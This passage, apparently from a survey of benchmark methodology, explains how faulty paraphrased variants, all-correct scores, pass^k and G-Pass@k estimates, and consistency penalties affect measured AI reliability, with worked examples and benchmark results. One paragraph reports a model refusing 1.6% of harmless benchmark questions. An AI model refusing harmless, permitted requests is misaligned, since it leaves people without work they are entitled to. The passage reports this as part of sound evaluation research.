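When variants are reworded freely, evaluators often use a second model to judge whether the meaning has changed. Golsefid combined several automatic checks, including one that the important numbers were still there and one that the new text implied the original. A model judge then looked for changes in meaning. Of 5,673 candidate variants, 4,473 (about 79%) passed.

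Each check misses some errors that the others must catch. Suppose a variant adds that Maya's brother gives two pencils back. The new text keeps all the original numbers and still implies everything in the old one, but the answer is now 21. Only the judge might catch this. Golsefid acknowledges that model judges may make systematic errors and recommends comparing a sample of their decisions with human ones. A judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the variants. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write paraphrases and, alongside three human annotators, to grade them, whereas *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes generating irrelevant clauses with one model and filtering them with a model from a different family.

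Model judges are usually checked against human annotators, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 variants made with the four perturbations most likely to damage a question (typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 found only five faults, a rate of about 0.2%, and agreed with human annotators on 94% of a smaller sample. If it passed nearly every variant in that sample too, the annotators must have faulted about 6% of them, far more than GPT-5 did.

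The rate of agreement between people has a similar weakness when faults are rare. In *BenchBench* (2026), two people checked 146 test questions written by language models for fatal flaws and agreed on 97.3% of the questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.32. The published figures imply that both people rejected one question and disagreed about four others.

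One remedy is to plant faults. When Romanou and colleagues had annotators rate paraphrases, about 5% of the items were deliberately poor, which showed whether the annotators were using the whole scale. But planted faults tend to be more obvious than natural ones, so an annotator who catches them may still miss a subtle change in meaning.

Researchers also check variants by reviewing the ones that systems fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, and Huang and colleagues rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from their key. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), reviewers examined 30 multiple-choice questions that several models failed after noise was added, and attributed 21 of the failures to the noise itself.

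A question that models fail may be faulty or just hard, so it should be inspected before it is deleted. *MMGist* (2026) reports that 12 models all failed 695 questions about images, and that people found defects in 27.8% of them. Deleting all 695 would have removed far more hard questions than faulty ones. Reviewing only failures also misses faults that help a system answer correctly, such as a paraphrase that gives away a step.

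Having people solve a variant without seeing the original or its answer may expose an ambiguity that an annotator who sees all three can easily miss. It can also show whether the variant is harder than the original, as in the contrast-set tests by Gardner and colleagues. Human solvers are expensive. They also make mistakes, so one wrong answer is not enough to reject a variant.

Small samples limit all of these checks. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed 10 random variants per template by hand. If all 10 are sound, as many as 26% of that template's variants could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level. A reviewer could easily miss a fault that appears only with certain values, such as a negative number of pencils, so it is safer to rule it out with a condition in the template.

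### How faulty variants lower a score

A few faulty variants barely affect average accuracy but can do serious damage to an *all-correct score*, the share of task families in which every required attempt succeeds. Suppose that 5% of variants are faulty, that the faults fall independently, and that a perfect system gets every sound variant right and every faulty one wrong. Its average accuracy is 95%. In families of four, the chance that all the variants are sound is

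0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.815,

so the perfect system can expect an all-correct score of only about 81%. Larger families make the problem worse.

| Faulty variants | Average accuracy of a perfect system | All-correct score, families of 4 | Families of 10 | Families of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
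| 10% | 90% | 65.6% | 34.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 found a fault rate of 0.2%, but the annotators' agreement with GPT-5 implies a rate of about 6%. The difference matters because, with families of four, the ceiling is 99% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher one.

The 81% figure depends on how the faults are spread across families. If a bad original or template spoils whole families, a 5% fault rate lowers the ceiling only to 95%. If every fault falls in a different family, the ceiling is 80%. A system may also get some faulty variants right, for example by choosing the reading the evaluator intended. If it gets them right half the time and faults are independent, its expected score rises to about 90%.

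Faulty variants distort comparisons between systems less than they distort the scores. With sound variants, Systems A and B complete about 90 and 66 families out of 100. If 5% of the variants are faulty and both systems always fail those, the expected numbers fall to about 73 and 53. System A still leads by about 20 families, down from 24, but an evaluator unaware of the faults would think both systems much more brittle than they are.

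## Scores that require every variant to be solved

Under an all-correct score, a system that fails one variant gets no credit for the whole family, even if the question itself is faulty. The size of the penalty depends on how many attempts the evaluator requires and whether the failures are concentrated in the same families or spread across different ones.

### All attempts or any attempt

Many researchers call the all-correct score *worst-case accuracy*, because each family gets the mark of its worst attempt. That name can also mean a much less strict measure, the accuracy on whichever complete set of versions went worst. *UGMathBench*, the collection of undergraduate problems in three randomised versions, shows how much the two can differ. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 68.02%, 67.95% and 68.04% on the three sets, so its worst-set accuracy was 67.95%, but it solved all three versions of only 56.3%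 of the problems. Its accuracy hardly changed between sets because the problems it lost in one set were offset by others it gained.

Evaluators who repeat the same task use *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it as a counterpart to *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a system solves a task with probability *p* on each independent run, then

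pass^k = *p*^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

A system that solves a task 70% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.2% and a pass^4 of 24.0%. At k = 1, both scores equal the success rate *p*, and increasing k raises pass@k and lowers pass^k. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can test several candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to a company whose agent gets one try with each customer.

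With many tasks, the evaluator has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose a system solves half the tasks every time and the other half 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is 90%, and its pass^4 is the average of 100% and 41.0%, or 70.5%. Raising that average accuracy to the fourth power would give only 65.6%.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k reflects how much a system's results vary from run to run, but a small gap can also come from consistent failure. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got all three attempts right on 31.2% of the 48 tasks in one category and at least one right on 54.2%. In another category, it failed every attempt on all 18 tasks, so the gap was zero.

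### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

An evaluator never sees *p*, only that *c* out of *n* runs succeeded. The standard estimate is

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, k) ÷ C(*n*, k),

where C(*n*, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of *n*. Suppose 8 of 10 runs succeed and k is 4. There are 210 ways to choose four runs out of ten, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 70 ÷ 210, or 33.3%. For pass@4, the evaluator counts the choices with at least one success. Only two runs failed, so every set of four includes a success and the estimate is 100%.

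Raising the observed success rate, 80%, to the fourth power gives a different result, 41.0%. The results differ because this shortcut amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026).

A small example shows the bias. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so the true pass^2 is 25%, and the evaluator makes only two runs. Both runs succeed 25% of the time, exactly one succeeds 50% of the time, and neither succeeds 25% of the time. The standard estimate in these three cases is 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages to the correct 25% when weighted by how often each case occurs. Squaring the observed success rate instead gives 100%, 25% and 0%, which averages to 37.5%. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k is also biased, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power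 (Laws)?* (2025) show, but it makes the score too low.

The standard estimate is zero whenever fewer than k runs succeeded. A task that a system solves in 19 of 20 runs gets an estimated pass^20 of zero, although a system with a 95% success rate would complete 20 runs in a row 35.8% of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave agents 20 runs at each of its business tasks, reports the biased shortcut for this reason. The zeros don't bias an average over many tasks, since other tasks with the same success rate will happen to succeed in all 20 runs and get 100%, but they mislead anyone who reads the figure for a single task.

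*CausalDS* (2026) notes that when *k* equals *n*, the formula reduces to whether every run succeeded. An evaluator who wants pass^4 will therefore get a steadier estimate from ten runs of each task than from four.

All of this assumes that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if each run leaves the environment unchanged for the next. If an agent cancels an order in its first run and nobody restores the database, it faces a different task in the second.

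### What average accuracy allows

Average accuracy limits how high or low an all-correct score can be. If *N* families have *k* attempts each and the average accuracy is *p*, then *Nk*(1 − *p*) of the *Nk* attempts fail.

- **Highest score.** A failed family can absorb at most k failures, so at least *N*(1 − *p*) families must fail. The score cannot exceed *p*.
- **Lowest score.** At worst, every failure lands in a different family, and *N*k(1 − *p*) families fail, or all of them if there are enough failures to go round. The score cannot be below 1 − k(1 − *p*), or below zero.

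Putting the two together,

max(0, 1 − k(1 − *p*)) ≤ all-correct score ≤ *p*.

With 90% accuracy and four attempts, the score lies between 60% and 90%, the range Systems A and B illustrated. If each of *k* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected score is *p*^k, which is 65.6% here.

| Average accuracy | Attempts per family | Lowest possible score | Independent failures | Highest possible score |
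|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 80% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 90% | 4 | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 90% | 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 90% | 16 | 0% | 18.5% | 90% |
| 96% | 4 | 84% | 84.9% | 96% |
| 96% | 16 | 36% | 52.0% | 96% |
| 99% | 16 | 84% | 85.1% | 99% |

If an accurate system's failures are independent, its score is already close to the lowest possible for its level of accuracy. The score can be much higher if the failures are concentrated on the same tasks.

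Within one family, a system with a given average success rate is less likely to solve every variant if its failures are concentrated on one variant than if they are spread evenly. A system with a 90% chance of solving each of four wordings solves all four 65.6% of the time. A system that always solves three of the wordings, and solves the fourth 60% of the time, has the same average but solves all four only 60% of the time. If the evaluator requires four successful runs on every wording, these rates fall to 18.5% and 13.0%.

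The table also shows that all-correct scores with different values of k aren't comparable. A system with 90% accuracy and independent failures scores 81.0%, 65.6%, 34.9% or 18.5% when k is 2, 4, 10 or 16. Taking the k-th root of the score would recover the 90% accuracy for System B, but it would overstate System A's accuracy, because System A scores 90% at every k and the fourth root of 90% is 97.4%.

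Changing k can reverse a ranking. A system that solves every version in 80% of the families and none in the rest scores 80% at any k. System B narrowly beats it with two versions per family, at 81.0%, but scores well below 80% with four.

### All-variants scores in mathematics

Three benchmarks of mathematical problems credit a question only if the model solves every variant, and each uses a different number of variants.

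*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) turned 501 questions with pictures into small programs that produce variants. Of these, 470 redraw the picture and the other 31 change only the text. The researchers generated ten variants per question and tested 14 models. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 64.8% of all answers right but solved all ten variants of only 35.3% of the questions.

The average number of wrong answers in a failed family helps explain such a drop. It is the total number of failures divided by the number of failed families, or k(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − score). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet this is 5.4 out of ten, so when it failed a family, it typically got several variants wrong rather than just one.

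Chance explains only a little of this inconsistency. When Zou and colleagues put the same 501 questions to GPT-4o five times, its answers matched its first answer 94.1% of the time. For 21.8% of the questions, it could solve some variants but failed others in every repetition. One of these questions is whether an absolute value function, shown as a V-shaped graph, is differentiable at zero. GPT-4o kept placing the corner at zero even when the graph had moved sideways, so it got most of the shifted variants wrong.

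The 20 students who took the *DynaMath* questions averaged 77.3%, but between them they covered only two of the ten variants of each question.

On *UGMathBench*, which has three versions of each problem, o1-mini averaged 68.0% and solved all three versions of 56.3% of the problems. These scores imply an average of 2.2 wrong answers per problem that it failed at least once. The researchers manually checked 100 such problems and found a similar rate, with 231 wrong answers among the 300 versions. o1-mini had failed all three versions of 56 of these problems, so most of its failures were like System A's, on problems that it could not solve in any form.

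The best all-correct score is 35.3% on *DynaMath* and 56.3% on the other benchmark, although the corresponding averages are similar. *DynaMath* requires ten correct answers and the other benchmark requires three, so the 21-point difference is not evidence that *DynaMath* questions provoke more brittleness.

Comparing an all-correct score with an average is just as misleading, and easier to do by accident. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, turned problems from three American competitions into templates and generated up to five variants of each. They report a loose score, the average over variants, and a strict score, which requires every variant to be solved. For their six smaller models, of about seven billion parameters, the published falls compare the ordinary average on the original problems with the strict score on the variants. The average fall in the loose score for the same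 six models is much smaller.

| Competition | Average relative fall, strict score | Average relative fall, loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 58.8% | 16.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9% | 14.3% |

Only the last column makes a fair comparison. A model that handled the new numbers as well as the old ones would still show a drop in the middle column, because it has to succeed up to five times instead of once. For example, Light-R1-7B-DS scored 78.6% on the original AMC problems, 75.8% on average over the variants and 54.9% under the strict rule. The new numbers lowered its score by 2.8 points, and the requirement to solve every variant lowered it by another 20.9.

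The steep rise down the middle column is also absent from the last column. The models were less accurate on the AIME problems to begin with, and a less accurate model loses a larger share of its score when it needs several successes in a row. Yao and colleagues use the loose score to look for memorisation, and the falls there are real, but they are about a third to a fifth of the size of the headline figures.

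Stronger models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 93.4% on the original AIME 2025 problems, averaged 87.0% across the variants, and scored 76.7% under the strict rule.

### Requiring most attempts instead of all

An all-correct score treats a system that fails one attempt in 16 exactly like one that fails all 16. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a softer measure, G-Pass@k, which is the chance that at least a set share of k attempts succeed. If the share is τ, the system needs *m* successes, where *m* is τk rounded up, and the estimate from *c* successes in *n* runs is

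G-Pass@k = the sum, for *j* from *m* to k, of C(*c*, *j*) × C(*n* − *c*, k − *j*) ÷ C(*n*, k).

In the earlier task with 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 210 ways to choose four runs, of which 112 contain exactly three successes and 70 contain four. A threshold of 75% counts both groups, so the estimate is 182 ÷ 210, or 86.7%, compared with 33.3% for pass^4. A threshold of 100% gives pass^k, and a threshold just above zero gives pass@k.

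Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on LiveMathBench, their own collection of competition and exam problems, and used those runs to estimate the results for 16 attempts.

| Model | At least half of 16 correct | At least 75% correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

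Gemini 1.5 Pro led Mistral Large by 16.5 points under the lenient threshold and trailed it by 1.9 under the strict one. A buyer would need both scores to see that Gemini could solve many more of the problems but Mistral was much more consistent on those it could solve.

The same formula works for variants instead of runs, and it makes the score less sensitive to faulty variants. If 5% of variants are faulty, a perfect system would solve every variant in only 81.5% of four-variant families, but it would solve at least three in 98.6% of families.

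However, with a threshold of three out of four, System B gets credit for 94.8% of families, since it usually fails no more than one version, while System A stays at 90%. The rule no longer penalizes brittleness, because the less consistent system scores higher at the same average accuracy. Liu and colleagues also define a summary score, mG-Pass@k, that averages the results over all thresholds above one half. With four attempts, it averages the three-out-of-four and four-out-of-four scores, so System A leads again, by 90% to 80.2%.

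### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, the best models got nearly all elementary questions right on a single attempt, which left little for an ordinary average to measure. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested whether the models could do so every time. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three edited versions. Images accompany 58% of the prompts. In one of these, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

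The edits change the task as well as its wording. In one family about coloured writing, the solver must name the colours of each word's second letter, each word's third letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant, with a new picture each time. A person who can do one of these can surely do the others, so they fit the definition of a task family, but they may not be equally hard.

Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. Their main measure, "family pass^4", is the chance that 16 attempts all succeed, four on each of the four prompts in a family. The name suggests only four attempts, but Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 80.5% is too low for that. The model averaged 95.6% on single attempts, so its score with four attempts per family, one on each prompt, would have been at least 82.4%.

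A family's score is the product of the pass^4 estimates for its four prompts, each based on six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four runs out of six.

| Successful runs on the four prompts, out of six each | Calculation | Family's score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 | 33.3% |
| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 | 0% |

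A model therefore loses two-thirds of the credit for a family if it fails one run in 24. The results below show how quickly small differences grow. The fourth column is the third column raised to the fourth power, which is the score each model would get if its success on one prompt in a family were independent of its success on the others.

| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, four attempts | Family score if prompts were unrelated | Actual family score |
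|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

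The top five models are within about two points of each other on single attempts but spread across 12 points on the family score. With only 136 families, the margins of error on those five family scores are about 4 to 6 points either way, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

### Steady failures on single prompts

The columns also separate chance from brittleness. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were spread evenly by chance over all its runs, it would solve 83.5% of prompts four times in a row. It solved 93.8%, so it tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly. Its failures clustered much less within families. Its family score of 80.5% is only about three points above the 77.4% it would get if its results on the four prompts were unrelated.

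The failures of the 12 best models closely match the usual description of brittleness. In 61 to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three in all six runs.

Nearly every model solved at least one attempt in practically every family, and Kelly and colleagues conclude from this that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability. But a model gets that credit for solving any one of four prompts in any of 16 attempts, which is a very low bar. The single-prompt figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are evidence against this conclusion. It solved 97.5% of prompts four times out of four and 97.9% at least once in four, so hardly any prompts had mixed results. It seems to have been unable to solve about 2% of the prompts (11) in the form it was given. Averaged over all the models, prompts that a model failed in all six runs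 account for roughly half the shortfall in the family score, and prompts with mixed results account for the rest.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11. So some of what the family score counts as brittleness may come from one version being harder than the others, at least for current models. People solved only the originals, so it is unknown whether they would also find such a version harder.

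### What the models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Fable was itself one of the models under test, but Gemini 4 Carbon attributed a similar share of the same failures (72%) to visual perception. The top nine models had family scores of 83 to 97% on text-only families and 64 to 89% on families with images.

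Extra reasoning helps much more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A family score therefore applies to a model at a particular reasoning setting. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's family score drops from 92.4% to 74.3% at low effort, although its single-attempt accuracy falls by only about three points.

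Requiring 16 successes also magnifies the effect of failures unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs. If those refusals had counted as correct, its family score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. That is reasonable for a measure of dependability, but the 4.4-point difference is not evidence of poor visual perception or arithmetic.

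It is also unclear how people would score, because nobody asked one person for all 16 answers in a family. Four people attempted each original with no more than pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and they answered 90.8% correctly on the 136 originals in the final benchmark. The top 12 models all beat that on single attempts across the whole benchmark. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each of 16 attempts would complete only 21% of the families. People's mistakes are probably less independent than this assumes, so 21% is not an estimate of human performance, but the benchmark cannot show that people are steadier than the best models.

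### Questions that models had already failed

The most important thing to know when reading these scores is that at least one model had already failed every prompt in the benchmark before the main test began. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all released before the summer of 2026, failed it at least once in four runs. They applied the same kind of filter to the edited versions, using two more models.

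Suppose older models fail 100 of 1,000 simple questions, and a benchmark keeps only those 100. A new model fails 15 of the 100 and none of the other 900. Its accuracy is 98.5% on the full set and 85% on the benchmark. Only the first figure indicates how often it will fail on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues likewise describe their questions as a selection of blind spots, not a fair sample of everyday requests. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score of 80.5% therefore does not mean that a fifth of ordinary simple tasks are unsafe to give it.

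The filter leaves out questions that were trivial for every model on the panel, but it can still include many that they nearly always got right. Five models with four runs each had 20 chances to fail an original question. If every model solved a question 95% of the time, the probability of at least one failure would be 64%. For the edited versions, seven models had 28 chances to fail, which raises the probability to 76%.

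Kelly and colleagues were right to filter both the originals and their edited versions. If only the originals had needed to cause a failure, some would have been included because of one unlucky run, and the unfiltered versions would have looked easier by comparison. With both filtered, each of the top 12 models scored about the same on the two sets, with a gap of at most 4.5 points. A later step lowered scores slightly. To cut each family from five prompts to four, they dropped a version with a suspected fault or, if there was none, a redundant version that models found easy.

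Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores, since none of the seven panel models is among the 18 in the main results, and 16 of the 18 came out after the questions were finished. The comparisons could still favor OpenAI's models, which hold three of the top four places. Three of the panel models were Google's, three were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's, so if new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the filter will have selected more for the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than for those of OpenAI's.

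A search for questions that models fail also turns up faulty questions, because even good models fail when the answer key is wrong. Of the 251 families that people found easy enough, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 after an audit, because of problems such as ambiguity, incorrect answers and edits that had changed the task. In a later check, about 3% of the remaining wrong answers were found to be possibly correct or defensible. That share is small, but GPT-6.2 Astra falls only 7.6 points, or about ten families, short of a perfect score. Each remaining faulty family could lower its score by up to 0.7 points, so three could account for more than a quarter of the shortfall.

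## Scores that deduct for inconsistency

Evaluators can give partial credit for a task family by deducting for inconsistency instead of requiring a system to solve every variant. They either subtract a measure of how much the results vary or compare accuracy on the variants with accuracy on the originals. Under several of these formulas, however, a system can lose points by solving more variants.

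### Subtracting the spread

The simplest deduction takes the share of a family's variants that the system solves, *p*, and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of its marks:

score = *p* − λ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Each mark is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard deviation is zero if the system solves all the variants or none, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if it solves half. The evaluator chooses λ, and a larger λ means a stricter penalty.

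System A solves either all or none of the variants in each family, so its score stays at 90% whatever λ is. System B's standard deviation averages 0.152 across families, so its score falls to 82.4% at λ = 0.5 and 74.8% at λ = 1.

| Variants solved | Average | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.433 | 3.3% | −18.3% |
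| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.433 | 53.3% | 31.7% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 1, a system that solves one variant scores lower than a system that solves none. With four variants, the first success adds 0.25 to the average and 0.433λ to the deduction, so it lowers the score whenever λ exceeds about 0.58. For *k* variants the threshold is 1/√(*k* − 1), which is 0.33 for ten variants and 0.14 for 50. An evaluator who adds variants without reducing λ can therefore unintentionally penalize a system for its first success.

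Subtracting the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), avoids this problem, because solving another variant always raises the score as long as λ is no more than 1. At λ = 1 the formula simplifies to *p*², which is the chance that two results drawn at random from the family, with replacement, are both correct. System A still scores 90% and System B scores about 83%.

Some researchers instead measure the spread between whole-test scores. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) tested a model on each dataset in 4 to 15 prompt formats and calculated the standard deviation of its overall scores across the formats. This measure would miss most of System B's inconsistency. If its 400 questions were split into four sets of 100, each containing one version from every family, the standard deviation of its set scores would be only about 3 points, because failures in one set would largely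 offset failures in another.

Hejabi and colleagues also measured how often the answers agreed. They cite Chatterjee and colleagues, who argue that variance in accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer to each wording.

### Comparing variants with originals

If *O* is accuracy on the originals and *V* is accuracy on the variants, the accuracy drop is *O* − *V* and the relative drop is (*O* − *V*) ÷ *O*. Some evaluators instead report the share of accuracy retained, *V* ÷ *O*.

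*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both absolute and relative drops in performance, because a larger absolute drop may only mean that a stronger agent had more to lose. The paper studies agents that build up a library of written instructions, called skills, during training. Rewording the skills without changing their meaning lowered one agent's success rate of 50.3% by 10.9 points, a relative drop of 22%. The same loss from 90% would be a relative drop of 12%.

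The loss can also be measured against what the skills had added. Under the most damaging edits, the agents' success rates were 5 to 13 points below their peaks, which erased 52 to 93% of the improvement over having no skills. Suppose a skill library raises success from 40% to 50% and rewording lowers it to 42%. The loss is 8 points, or 16% of the agent's peak success rate, but it is 80% of the library's benefit, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether the library is worth maintaining.

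Systems A and B both have an expected drop of zero. A drop calculated over a whole test is a net change, so opposite flips cancel out. If the test pairs 100 originals with one variant each, System B is expected to solve nine originals whose variants it fails and nine variants whose originals it fails, which makes 18 flips and no drop. Faghih and colleagues saw much the same thing in real models. Counting the flips in each direction separately is an easy fix.

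Rabanser and colleagues use a capped version of the ratio,

min(*V* ÷ *O*, 1),

to measure robustness. The cap prevents an agent from earning a bonus by doing better under altered conditions. It also hides some brittleness. A system that solves 60% of the originals and 90% of the variants gets a perfect 1, although its results clearly depend on the version.

The cap also introduces a small bias. System A scores exactly 1. System B's uncapped ratio would vary around 1 by chance, and the cap lowers any ratio above 1 to 1 but leaves lower ratios unchanged. With 100 originals and 300 variants, B would average about 0.98. The gap between the systems shrinks as the test grows, so it is weak evidence of a difference in brittleness.

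Ratios can also fall when a system improves. Suppose a system solves 80% of the originals and 72% of the variants, for a ratio of 0.9. If it then learns to solve 90% of the originals and still solves 72% of the variants, its ratio falls to 0.8. A system that solves only 10% of each has a ratio of 1. Multiplying the ratio by accuracy on the originals gives accuracy on the variants, since *O* × (*V* ÷ *O*) = *V*. An evaluator who wants a single number that includes ability may as well report that accuracy directly.

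### Scoring steadiness alone

For repeated runs of the same task, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. They average it over all the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and a task that succeeds half the time gets 0. The formula is the same as 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it subtracts the variance of the marks as a share of the largest variance possible.

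The measure gives System A a score of 1 and System B an expected score of 0.73 when it is applied to variants instead of runs. B's expected score depends on the number of versions in each family, because results from only a few versions often agree by luck. It would be 0.82 with two versions per family and would approach 0.64 as the number of versions grew.

System A would still score 1 if it failed all 100 families. If a system improves from solving none of four variants to solving two, its score falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues chose this design deliberately because they want to measure reliability independently of accuracy. The design does no harm if readers see the accuracy next to the score.

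The danger is greater when several such measures are combined into one score. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence. An agent that failed nearly every task in the same way, at the same cost, and correctly predicted its failures could score close to 1. They leave safety out of the average because a good average could hide rare catastrophic failures.

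Agreement scores also don't measure correctness. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested models on each question in 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, added strings and different levels of randomness. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers matched. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger one gave matching answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller one to 56%.

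With four versions per family, System B would give the same answer to all four in about 66% of families, and System A in 90 to 100%, depending on how often it repeated its wrong answers. Agreement also becomes less likely as configurations are added. A model with an independent 97% chance of success in each of 24 configurations would get all 24 right only 48% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compare each agreement score with the agreement expected by chance at the same accuracy.

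### Averaging the worst results

An evaluator can also average only the worst share of a family's results. If the evaluator uses the worst half of four variants, a system gets 100% for solving all four, 50% for solving three and 0% for solving two or fewer. For families of four, this matches mG-Pass@k, the summary score of Liu and colleagues, so System A again leads System B by 90% to 80.2%. Using the worst quarter gives the all-correct score, and using all the variants gives ordinary average accuracy.

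Solving more variants never lowers this score, but it doesn't always raise it, because the first two successes in a family of four earn nothing. The rule suits evaluators who care about unfavourable wordings but don't want one faulty variant to erase a whole family's credit.

An evaluator can also score the whole test once for each kind of perturbation and average the lowest few totals. This helps identify the most damaging perturbations, but chance makes the lowest totals look worse than they are. Suppose 50 kinds of perturbation are equally harmless and each total has a standard error of 3 points. The five lowest totals will still average about 5 points below the overall mean.

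Harmonic means put even more weight on bad results. A harmonic mean is the number of results divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a result of 0.01 adds 100 to that sum, while a result of 1 adds only 1. If 99 tasks score 1 and one task scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.99 and the harmonic mean is 0.50. If any result is zero, the harmonic mean is zero too.

SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents try to make existing software run faster, combines its results in this way. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined eight entries on the SWE-fficiency leaderboard and found that the worst ten tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in an entry's score. Limiting how much a bad task could lower the score changed the rank of six of the eight entries and reversed eight of the 28 head-to-head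 comparisons.

Measurement noise makes such heavy weights harder to defend. Chen and colleagues also reran the benchmark's own reference solutions three times on each of four types of machine. The solutions to only 411 of the 498 tasks met the benchmark's original standard for a valid speed-up in every run.

A harmonic mean taken across families can favour the less consistent system. System A scores zero because ten of its families are at zero, while System B will usually have no family at zero and score about 86%. The more consistent system ranks higher only if the evaluator takes the harmonic mean within each family. When each answer is marked right or wrong, that gives the same result as the all-correct score.

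### A neuroimaging benchmark with two deductions

*The AI Neuroscientist* (2026) describes an agent that analyses recordings of brain activity made with near-infrared light, and a benchmark that compares it with two general-purpose models. Each agent attempts every task five times. Its final score is its average mark, from 0 to 1, minus up to 0.5 for using different tools across attempts and up to 0.5 for producing different numbers, with a minimum of zero. The task stays the same each time, so the benchmark measures inconsistency across runs rather than brittleness.

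The deduction for tools is

0.5 × (1 − *S*),

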